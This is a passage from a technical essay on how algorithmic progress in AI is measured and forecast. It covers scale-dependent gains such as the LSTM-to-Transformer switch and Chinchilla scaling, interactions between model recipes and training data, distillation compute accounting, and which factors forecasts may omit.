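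Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call algorithmic improvements compute-dependent if they help more at larger scales, and compute-independent if they help about equally at every scale. They tested several of each in small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent improvements gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had about no net effect on the larger ones. This difference is in the expected direction, but the tests did not show a large gain from compute-dependent improvements at either size.

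They also class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain from published translation results. The basic version matched a competing system that had used about 20 times as much compute, and the larger version matched one that had used about 50 times as much. The gain rises with scale here too, although the second competing system was an ensemble of several models, which takes more compute to reach a given score.

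### Counting compute growth more than once

The earlier rule for growth rates was that the growth of effective compute equals the growth of compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency. With a scale-dependent gain, part of the second term depends on the first. If η is the percentage by which the gain rises when compute rises by 1%, the rule becomes

growth of effective compute = (1 + η) × growth of compute + growth from new methods

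For two power laws, η = α′/α − 1. If the curves are parallel, η is zero and the earlier rule applies. In the invented example, η is 0.5, so each 1% of extra compute counts as 1.5%.

The two rules can fit the same history and still give different forecasts. Suppose that compute has grown 5× a year and that researchers have measured algorithmic progress of 3× a year. If η is 0.5, growth in compute supplied 5^0.5, or 2.2×, of that progress, and new methods supplied only 1.3×. The forecasts for effective compute then depend on what happens to compute:

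| Future growth in compute per year | Forecast with algorithms fixed at 3× | Forecast with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 30× | 42× |
| 5× | 15× | 15× |
| 2.2× (half the exponential rate) | 6.7× | 4.5× |
| None | 3× | 1.3× |

After five years without growth in compute, effective compute reaches 243 times its starting level in the first forecast and about four times in the second.

Compute growth can contribute to progress in a third way. In the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods, so the last term of the equation also slows when compute growth does. This effect on how soon somebody finds a method is separate from η's effect on the size of the gain once the method exists.

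η can also be negative. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by a research organisation in August 2026, cites a finding that filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones. With enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. A developer who measured that gain in small models would overestimate it at the frontier.

### LSTMs against Transformers

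*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, provides the main evidence for large scale-dependent gains. It compares the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly.

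The experiments used very small models, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer, an LSTM based on the best practice of 2017, and an old-style Transformer in which they had reversed four later improvements, including the way the model represents word order. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and each design had its own search for the best learning rate. The fitted curves in the revised version of November 2026 have these slopes:

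| Design | Exponent | Fall in reducible error per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Old-style Transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two Transformers have almost the same slope, so the later improvements mainly shifted the curve. The change from the LSTM to the Transformer made it steeper. To reach an error of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a lower and therefore harder error, it needed 29 times as much. (The first version, from 2025, gave 6.3× at 5.3 and 26× at 4.4.)

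These exponents give an η of about 0.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 5× a year, the advantage grows about 1.9× a year even without new ideas. From 10^15 to 10^22 FLOP, it would grow from about 8× to roughly 4,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues made a more careful extrapolation of the same kind, which also included smaller improvements. In the revised version, the total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360× at 2023 compute budgets. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a log scale: the switch from LSTM to Transformer, and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Everything else together contributes a factor of less than 3.

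The first version reported a larger total for 2023, 6,930×, with 89% from scale-dependent changes. The 91% often quoted from it is for its 2025 estimate, a total of 21,400×. The revision halved the headline gain but hardly changed the shares. Ho's estimate of 22,000× from published models, which the study set out to explain, is now about 6.5 times the study's total instead of 3.2 times. Better data could explain much of this gap, since the study used one dataset throughout. In a comparison it cites, one carefully built dataset gave a tenfold gain, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

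The study took its 2023 compute budgets from a trend for notable AI models, which reaches only about 10^23 FLOP in 2024 or 2025. The largest runs used far more compute, and the Transformer's advantage would be even larger at that scale if the fitted slopes held.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second change was in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, not in the model's design. Training compute depends on both, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

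DeepMind researchers revised this advice in 2022, in the work that produced the Chinchilla model. They found that model size and training data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. Later studies traced Kaplan's result to its use of small models, a parameter count that left some out, and a warm-up period that was the same length in every run.

The two rules happen to agree for fairly small runs and then diverge. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla law as Gundlach and colleagues apply it gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. They assumed that this law is correct, calculated the error of a model built by Kaplan's rule, and worked out how much compute a well-balanced model would need for the same error. Their formula gives these gains from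 the change of rule:

| Compute with Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

The gain first shrinks and then grows as compute increases, so no single pair of exponents describes it. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would have shown no benefit. The calculation also overstates the field's gain if developers were not following Kaplan's rule, because anyone who trained a smaller model on more text before 2022 had already avoided part of the waste.

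### The choice of reference method

With parallel curves, the choice of reference method affects the size of a gain but not its growth rate. A tenfold gain over one method might be a fortyfold gain over an older one, but both would grow at the same rate. When gains depend on scale, the choice of reference method can affect the growth rate too.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers, each trained with the same method but more compute than the last. All of them use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. Their gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year because the Transformers improve faster with compute. The study assumes a constant 2× gain over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the growth rate for that comparison is zero.

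A gain of 63% a year compounds to a factor of 50 over eight years. A developer who kept training LSTMs would fall behind by that factor. But nobody at the frontier trains LSTMs any more, and we can't tell from the factor whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

A forecaster can use either architecture as the reference, as long as they use it consistently. With the LSTM as the reference, each 1% increase in compute adds 1.39% to effective compute, and each 1% increase in effective compute lowers the error by 0.067%. With the modern Transformer as the reference, each 1% increase in compute adds 1% to effective compute and lowers the error by 0.093%. The results are the same, because 1.39 × 0.067 ≈ 0.093. Combining the Transformer's slope of 0.093 with a rate of algorithmic progress measured against the LSTM counts the Transformer's advantage twice.

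Hernandez and Brown measured their 25-fold gain on ImageNet in runs of less than 10^18 FLOP, but they multiplied it by the growth in compute up to AlphaGo Zero. If newer image classifiers improve faster with added compute than older ones, the gain at that larger scale was more than 25-fold, which is another reason to treat the figure as a lower bound. Their data give little evidence of this, since efficiency improved at almost the same rate at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. But the two accuracy targets are close together compared with the range of compute over which they applied the result.

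### How far the curves can be extended

The Transformers in the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP each and the LSTMs less than 10^17, while the conclusions concern runs of 10^22 or 10^23. Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, called this "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slopes greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding fixed the result measured at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

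The statistical fit is very good, so most of the uncertainty comes from elsewhere. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so with better settings the LSTM's curve might be steeper than the one in the study. Something similar happened with optimisers, the procedures that update a model's parameters. Researchers long thought that an older optimiser was much worse than the modern one for Transformers, until somebody found settings that closed most of the gap. On the other hand, the passages in the experiments were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid some of the Transformer's advantage on longer texts.

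In every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the measured gain, so the sources of the gain are much more certain than its total size. The study is reasonable evidence that η is above zero for the change to Transformers, but the value of 0.39 is much less reliable at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^17.

Theory can't yet establish how the exponents of scaling laws depend on the choice of algorithm. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, this is an important gap, and the rigorous theory of scaling laws does not cover Transformers.

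The dependence on one study is a separate weakness. Steven Byrnes bases much of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* on it, and Forethought's analysis also starts from it, so their agreement adds little evidence. The studies of published models do not provide an independent check either. Ho and colleagues recognised that algorithmic progress might change the effect of compute on capability, but they had too little data to test this and assumed no change. More experiments on the Transformer's slope, especially larger ones, would help most. For now, the best additional evidence concerns mixture-of-experts models.

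### Mixture-of-experts models

For the mixture-of-experts design, Gundlach and colleagues used a gain of at most 2× from earlier papers instead of running their own tests, and they treated it as the same at every scale. Several studies suggest that the gain is larger and increases with scale.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, to measure how much more compute a dense model needs to match a mixture-of-experts model. They varied the number and size of the mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks, and the share of them used for each token. For a given design, the gain rose with compute as a power law. They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its sub-networks for each token.

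They then tested the prediction with two larger models. One used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. After both were trained on the same trillion tokens, the first had a slightly lower error and had used less than a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale. The evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from the smaller runs, mostly between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

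The gain from this design grows more slowly with compute than the Transformer's does. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted implies that the gain increases by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to an η of 0.1. If the trend continued, the gain would be about 11× at 10^24 FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) also found that the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Forethought takes a gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP from this paper, well above what Tian and colleagues found.

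Part of the disagreement may come from how much text the models are trained on. A reader of the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* pointed to experiments in which each design had the best amount of data for its compute. The reader estimated that a model using an eighth of its sub-networks had a gain of 3× but needed three times as many tokens per active parameter, and that one using a thirty-second had a gain of 6× but needed six times as many. Comparisons that train both designs on the same amount of text would then understate the gain.

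The evidence is mixed. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that a 2022 study found diminishing benefits as models grew, possibly because it held the dataset fixed. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), derives the same exponents as for dense models when only active parameters are counted, and describes conditions in which extra experts mainly shift the curve. The newer experiments are the better guide to current models because both use many small experts. If their results hold, Gundlach and colleagues have understated the share of progress that depends on scale.

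### Progress without much more compute

The best models kept improving through a period in which their training compute barely rose. If most algorithmic progress came from applying existing methods at growing scale, it should have slowed sharply during that period. Epoch AI's newsletter cites the continued improvement as evidence against scale dependence as a full explanation, and Ho thinks better data explains it more easily. Better data could make the scaling curve steeper, so the two explanations overlap. But if the curve steepens while compute is flat, that is a new improvement and belongs in the last term of the amended equation.

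The LSTM result is also less relevant to recent years than the large totals suggest, because leading language models have been Transformers since about 2018. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated algorithmic progress since 2019 at 3.5× a year. They took the effect of compute from families of modern Transformers, so the LSTM's shallower slope cannot have inflated that figure. The scale-dependent gains since 2018 come from the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, from mixture of experts, and perhaps from some of post-training.

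Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, at the end of 2024. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient, which seemed implausible to Ho because the two designs look fairly similar. At 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below DeepSeek-V3's scale, Chinchilla's rule improves efficiency by about 18× and mixture of experts by about 11×, or roughly 200× together. Either data, post-training and smaller improvements supply the remaining factor of 5,000, or 10× a year is too fast for the period as a whole.

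The gains from post-training may also depend on scale, though nobody has measured this well. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. GPT-2, for example, would probably have gained little from the methods that produced the first reasoning models. Forethought thinks the gains from this kind of training probably rise with scale, but acknowledges that the evidence is only suggestive.

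### Consequences for one-factor models

Scale dependence most distorts forecasts based on algorithms alone, because their yearly rate comes from a period of fast growth in compute and includes whatever that growth added to scale-dependent gains. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain by 2025 with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which reduces the gain over ten years from roughly 140,000× to 600×. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so it is a poor guide to progress over a second decade at 10^18 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a similar contrast, with progress of 1.5× a year for small models and 2.5× at the frontier.

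That paper also describes an extreme case in which capability is min(A, C) × C. Better algorithms help only until A reaches C, so if compute is fixed, capability cannot exceed C². This matters for limits on training compute and for the idea that AI systems could improve themselves rapidly without more chips.

The effect of scale dependence on a compute-only forecast depends on which scaling curve the forecaster uses. A forecast based on an old method's curve omits a gain that grows with scale, so it underestimates progress by more than the simple product would suggest. If the forecaster uses a current method's curve, the steeper slope already includes that gain, and the forecast omits only new methods. If those contribute less than the measured rates imply, the omission is smaller too. Scale dependence is therefore a partial defence of compute-only forecasts, since some of the progress they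 leave out does follow compute.

Past experience with fixed compute is weak evidence of what researchers would find if they had to work with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Neither past rate would then be a reliable guide to future progress.

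Growth in compute may also make new methods easier to find. Forethought points out that if nobody had discovered the Transformer in 2017, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a huge margin at today's scale. Developers with more compute can notice improvements that they would miss or reject in smaller experiments. Forecasters who track only compute would miss the next such improvement until it had changed the slope of the trend, while those who track only algorithms would expect it to arrive on schedule even if nobody could afford the runs that reveal it.

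## Whether separate improvements multiply with one another

Effective compute is the product A × C, where A is the gain from everything that differs between the new method and the old one. That product follows from the way researchers define A. It is a separate claim that A is itself a product, with one factor for each improvement:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

Efficiency gains from separate improvements often don't multiply. If one change doubles efficiency and another triples it, a developer can't assume that the two together will give a sixfold gain.

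### Gains measured apart and together

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and undid four improvements one at a time. A newer formula for the artificial neurons gave a gain of 1.17×, and a better way to represent word order gave 1.44×. Changes in normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave about 2×, and a newer learning-rate schedule gave less than 5%. Multiplied together, these gains come to 3.55×, but the modern model's measured gain over one that lacked all four improvements was only 1.33×.

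For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain from the separate improvements was 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the four later improvements, because switching architecture contributes about 6× to both figures.

One common reason for a shortfall is that two improvements fix the same weakness. For example, two changes might each stop training from breaking down at high learning rates. Whichever comes first allows faster training, and the second then has little left to fix. In other cases, improvements work well only in combination. The invented gains below show that either relationship can make a product too large, depending on how researchers measure the separate gains:

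| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Both | Product if each is added to the old method | Product if each is removed from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2× | 3× | 6× | 6× | 6× |
| Fix the same weakness | 2× | 3× | 4× | 6× | 2.7× |
| Work better together | 2× | 3× | 9× | 6× | 13.5× |

In the second row, removing A lowers the gain from 4× to 3×, and removing B lowers it from 4× to 2×. A and B therefore appear to be worth only 1.3× and 2×, because when one is removed, the other makes up part of the loss.

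Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a modern model and got a product that was too large, which fits the last row better than the second. They explain the result similarly, comparing the test to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. They also note that the optimiser Adam helps Transformers, although most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

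The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Curves fitted to many runs give a combined gain of 1.33× for the four improvements, whereas individual training curves give 2.7× for the same four and 5.9× for the whole path from the LSTM. The separate gains were not based on fitted curves, so 2.7× is arguably the fairer comparison, and the product of 3.55× is then only about 1.3 times too large. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.33× when they estimated the total gain at 2023 compute budgets. With 3.55×, their total of 3,360× would have been about 9,000×.

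### Seven years of models and data

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger test of the same question, with model design as one factor and training data as the other. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a much larger web crawl.

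They trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and some of them at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every model used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and read passages of the same length. Prediction error would not have been a fair measure, since the models learned from different text, so Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The gains at 10^19 FLOP were:

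| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Product of the two | 1.88× | 44× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× | 15× |

The joint gain is about a third of the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han put the joint rate at 1.49× to 1.65× a year, or 11× to 20× over the six years, while even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26×. However, these ranges cover only one standard deviation, and Patel and Han think the true uncertainty is larger because they could tune the learning rate only roughly.

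If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data, the newer recipe gives a 3.7× gain on the old data but only about 1.25× on the new data (the joint gain of 15× divided by the 12× from data alone). On a log scale, data then account for 92% of the joint gain if they improve first and 52% if the recipe does. Data contributed more in either order, but the experiment doesn't determine how much more.

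### Additive scores

Patel and Han nevertheless concluded that data and recipes hardly interact. They modelled the 49 scores as the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect, and the sum explained 88% of the variance. This is compatible with a joint gain far below the product, as a simple calculation shows. If the 2019 combination scores 30 and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the gains they measured correspond to these scores:

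| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 30.0 | 40.8 |
| 2025 recipe | 35.7 | 41.8 |

The new recipe adds 5.7 points on the old data but only 1.0 on the new data. Adding separate effects for recipe and data still explains 94% of the variance in these four scores, because most of the variance comes from the large difference between the two datasets. A figure of 88% therefore can't rule out an interaction that removes most of the recipe's benefit.

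Compute-equivalent gains may not multiply even if score improvements add exactly. On a hard test, a weak model is close to guessing, and extra compute adds few points at first. Suppose the first 5 points above the old score require ten times the compute, and the next 5 require a further threefold increase. Two improvements that each add 5 points are then 10× gains on their own, but together they add 10 points, which is a 30× gain rather than 100×. When scores add, gains multiply only if each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

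Some of the gap may also be noise. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once, and a few of their results were odd. For example, the Pile, a 2021 dataset, did worse than the older OpenWebText. They suggest that its scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions helped little with questions written in ordinary English. Training with their version of the GPT-3 recipe was also unstable on the Pile, so at least one recipe and dataset combined badly.

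### Data as a third factor

About a year earlier, Beren Millidge had proposed an experiment of this kind in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge argued that data explained most of what forecasters called algorithmic progress, and that they should track compute, algorithms and data separately. For example, Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training set-up. Millidge also pointed to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. Millidge argued from experience in the field, without detailed measurements, and Patel and Han's result supports the argument at small scale.

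Separating out data splits the algorithmic factor without enlarging it:

effective compute = C × A(recipe) × A(data) × interaction

In Patel and Han's experiment, the interaction term is about one-third. Most existing estimates of algorithmic progress already include data, so a forecaster who adds data to one of them as a new factor would count it twice.

The split is useful because the two kinds of progress have different limits. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from one web crawl, Common Crawl, and developers can select from a fixed stock of text only so many times. They can also pay experts to write new material or generate it with other models, but Patel and Han tested neither. Gains from data also depend heavily on the test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which hardly anyone tests.

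### Better data at larger scale

The largest runs in the experiment used about a fifty-millionth of the compute that went into Grok 4. Patel and Han suspect that better recipes were valuable mainly because they kept training stable as models and clusters grew, which made larger runs possible. Small runs can't show this benefit. They also expect careful data selection to matter less in large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Both effects would make recipes more important relative to data at larger scales. The experiment's joint rate of 1.57× a year is well below Ho's estimates for published models, partly, they suggest, because some gains appear only at scale.

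The evidence on filtering supports the second point. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low, but with enough compute it gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters.

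Long training runs repeat a small filtered dataset many times, and the model learns less each time. Large models can also learn something from very poor text. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without them, while a 15-million-parameter model did worse. Filtering data and increasing model size therefore partly fix the same weakness, because both keep bad text from interfering with what a model learns from good text.

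Filtering is still useful. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all of Common Crawl, about 240 trillion tokens, would start to beat training on one standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Below that level, developers may do best to filter less strictly as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that small runs did best on the top 3% of documents, and predicted that runs of 10^23 FLOP would do best on the top 10% of one collection and the top 30% of another. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studied models that learn from images and captions, also found that the advantage of a filter that kept a tenth of the data shrank as compute grew and eventually reversed.

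### The teacher's compute

Distillation and synthetic data, which is training text that other models generate, can make data look more valuable than it is. Both often rely on a larger model, the teacher, whose compute may be missing from the student's total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists three uses of compute in distillation: training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student.

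DistilBERT, the small copy of BERT that took 3% of its teacher's training compute, shows how much the accounting matters. If n students share one teacher, each is responsible for 1/n of the teacher's training. Leaving out the cost of running the teacher, and ignoring the student's slightly lower performance, the gain over training BERT directly is 1/(0.03 + 1/n):

| Students per teacher | Efficiency gain |
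|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97× |
| 10 | 7.7× |
| 100 | 25× |
| Teacher's training not counted | 33× |

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better use of compute. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a level of student compute that depends on the student's size, beyond which ordinary training catches up. The paper also found that a student can get worse when its teacher becomes too capable for it to imitate, so improving the teacher does not always add to the gain from distillation.

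Forecasts of the best models also shouldn't include the full gain from distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't let a training run as large as the largest so far reach higher capabilities, because no stronger teacher model exists yet.

Synthetic data can also make a model look more efficient than it is, because Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out the compute used to generate the data. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI says that generating the data took about 25% as much compute as the pre-training budget. Leaving this out would by itself make phi-4 look about 1.25 times as efficient as it was. The 25% figure doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the text.

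The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set yet another boundary. When developers check whether a model exceeds the legal compute threshold, they must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including any samples they discard. They can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train a teacher model for distillation. Two developers can therefore report different totals for similar work. For a forecast, using the same boundary throughout matters more than which boundary is chosen, because compute left out of C shows up as a gain in A.

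### Combining gains in a forecast

The most reliable way to estimate a combined gain is to train one model with all the improvements and another with none, and compare them. Gains measured in sequence also multiply, as long as each is measured with all the earlier improvements in place and the performance target stays the same. For example, if method B needs half the compute of method A, and method C needs a third of the compute of method B, then C needs a sixth of the compute of A.

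A forecaster who has only separate gains should first remove any already counted in the compute figure, such as better use of the chips. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a developer buys more chips and engineers then bring utilisation from 40% back to 60%, which looks like a 1.5× gain.

The forecaster should then discount the product of the remaining gains. On a log scale, the joint gain was 67% of the predicted gain in Gundlach and colleagues' full comparison and 71% in Patel and Han's. Raising the product to the power of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable first guess, though it rests on two small-scale experiments. Five improvements that each double efficiency would give about 11× instead of 32×. The forecast needs a wide range because the four later Transformer improvements achieved only 23% of their predicted gain on a log scale, and the same discount would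 reduce the 32× to about 2×.

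## Which factors can be left out of a forecast

No forecast can include everything that affects effective compute. Hernandez and Brown concluded that neither compute nor algorithmic efficiency is "negligible over meaningful horizons", but they gave no rule for deciding when another factor is negligible. As an example of "a detail of the model", Hernandez gave Koehler and colleagues a factor that takes about five years to double. The example makes sense once one works out how far each doubling moves the forecast date and how often doublings occur.

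### A test for details

The following test is a synthesis, not a rule that Hernandez and Brown proposed. A forecaster can treat a factor as a detail if it meets three conditions:

- Over the forecast's horizon, its logarithm is small compared with the uncertainty in the factors that the forecast keeps.
- It does not rise and fall together with those factors.
- No scenario under study would make it large.

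If effective compute grows 15× a year (5× from compute and 3× from algorithms, as in the earlier illustration), an extra gain of F brings every threshold forward by log F / log 15 years. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the uncertainty in the date if algorithmic efficiency grows anywhere from 2× to 6× a year.

| Omitted factor | Shift in a date 1 year away | 3 years away | 10 years away |
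|---|---|---|---|
| One-off doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| One-off tenfold gain | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Growth of 5% a year | 0.2 months | 0.6 months | 2 months |
| Growth of 3× a year | 5 months | 15 months | 49 months |
| *Range from efficiency growth of 2× to 6× a year* | *5 months* | *14 months* | *46 months* |

A one-off doubling is two-thirds as large as the uncertainty range one year ahead, but only a fifteenth as large ten years ahead, so one-off gains become minor details in longer forecasts. Steady growth stays the same size relative to the range, because its effect and the range both increase in proportion to time. Growth of 5% a year stays at about a twentieth of the range, while growth of 3× a year exceeds the range at every horizon, so a forecaster can never leave it out. Hernandez's example of a doubling every five years comes to about an eighth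 of the range, a shift of six months after a decade.

How small a factor must be to leave out depends on the purpose of the forecast, but a third of the range is a reasonable limit for a factor of uncertain size. If such a factor is independent of the others, it widens the total by only 5%. If it always moved together with them, the widths would add and the total would be 33% wider, which is why the second condition is needed. Leaving out a gain of known size always shifts the forecast in the same direction, but the forecaster can correct for this by moving the date by three months, without modelling anything.

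The third condition matters because a factor can be small on current trends but large in the scenario the forecaster wants to study. If compute stopped growing and efficiency still grew 3× a year, a one-off doubling would equal almost eight months of progress instead of three, and a tenfold gain more than two years.

### Dollars, hours and operations

A factor can also be a detail for one question and essential for another. DAWNBench, the Stanford contest mentioned earlier, measured the cost in dollars of training an image classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The starting figure below comes from Hernandez and Brown. The others come from the April 2018 results in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* and from the final results that Stanford DAWN published in 2020:

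| Date of entry | Lowest cost | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | $2,323 | |
| January 2018 | $358 | 6.5× |
| April 2018 | $49.30 | 7.3× |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | 3.9× |
| March 2020 | $7.43 | 1.7× |

Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, but the contest did not open until November that year, so the year given in the final results must be the right one. The 184-fold fall therefore took about ten months. The fall would be 88-fold if measured from $1,112.64, which *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* gives as the cost of the organisers' original entries.

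At a steady rate, a tenfold fall in FLOP over four years is a 1.6× fall in ten months, which leaves a cost reduction of more than 100× to be explained by faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and better utilisation. Some of that remainder was probably algorithmic, since several entrants saved operations by starting with small versions of the images. Even so, a 2018 forecast of dollar costs could have left out the long-run algorithmic trend more safely than the other factors. A forecast of FLOP could have left out cloud prices entirely.

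Extrapolating the first year's fall in cost would have been a mistake, because the lowest cost fell by a factor of only 1.7 over the next 18 months. Much of the early gain probably came from fixing inefficient entries, and those fixes can't be repeated.

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much it can add to progress. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) found that some of the best entries used as little as a tenth of their chips' capacity. Entries that ran on many machines could spend more than half their time passing data between them. Those entries had a lot of room to improve, but a developer whose chips already run at 40% of their rated speed can gain at most 2.5× from utilisation. When growth is 15× a year, that equals about four months of progress. A forecast that counts completed operations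 already reflects utilisation, so it needs no adjustment for this gain.

Changes in cloud prices can alter the dollar cost of training without any technical progress. The April 2018 results list an entry from fast.ai, a group that teaches and studies deep learning, at $72.40 for about three hours of training. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) appears to describe the same run at a cost 2.9 times lower, probably because of a lower hourly rate for the same machines.

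A forecast of training time must include the number of chips, which is nearly irrelevant to a forecast of cost because adding chips shortens a run much more than it changes the bill. By April 2018, the fastest entry took half an hour, while the organisers' original entries had taken over ten days. It used half of a "pod", a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The organisers put the speedup at 477-fold, but the lowest cost had fallen only 23-fold from their starting figure.

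### Number precision and single design changes

Chips work faster when they store each number with fewer bits. The V100, the Nvidia chip in many DAWNBench entries, had a peak speed of 15.7 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers and 125 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Developers got much less than this eightfold speedup in practice. In fast.ai's entry, about 85% of the time went to steps that did not use the chip's fast 16-bit circuits, according to Coleman and colleagues.

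As with utilisation, only a forecaster who starts from dollars or a number of chips has to add the gain from lower precision. The gain is limited because there are only so many bits to remove. If each halving of the bits doubled the speed, going from 16 bits to 4 would make training 4× faster, which equals six months of progress at 15× a year. The gain could be smaller, since rounding can harm training. Simply switching to 16 bits used to prevent models from learning, until researchers found a way to rescale the numbers, and in 2018 most attempts with 8 bits still failed.

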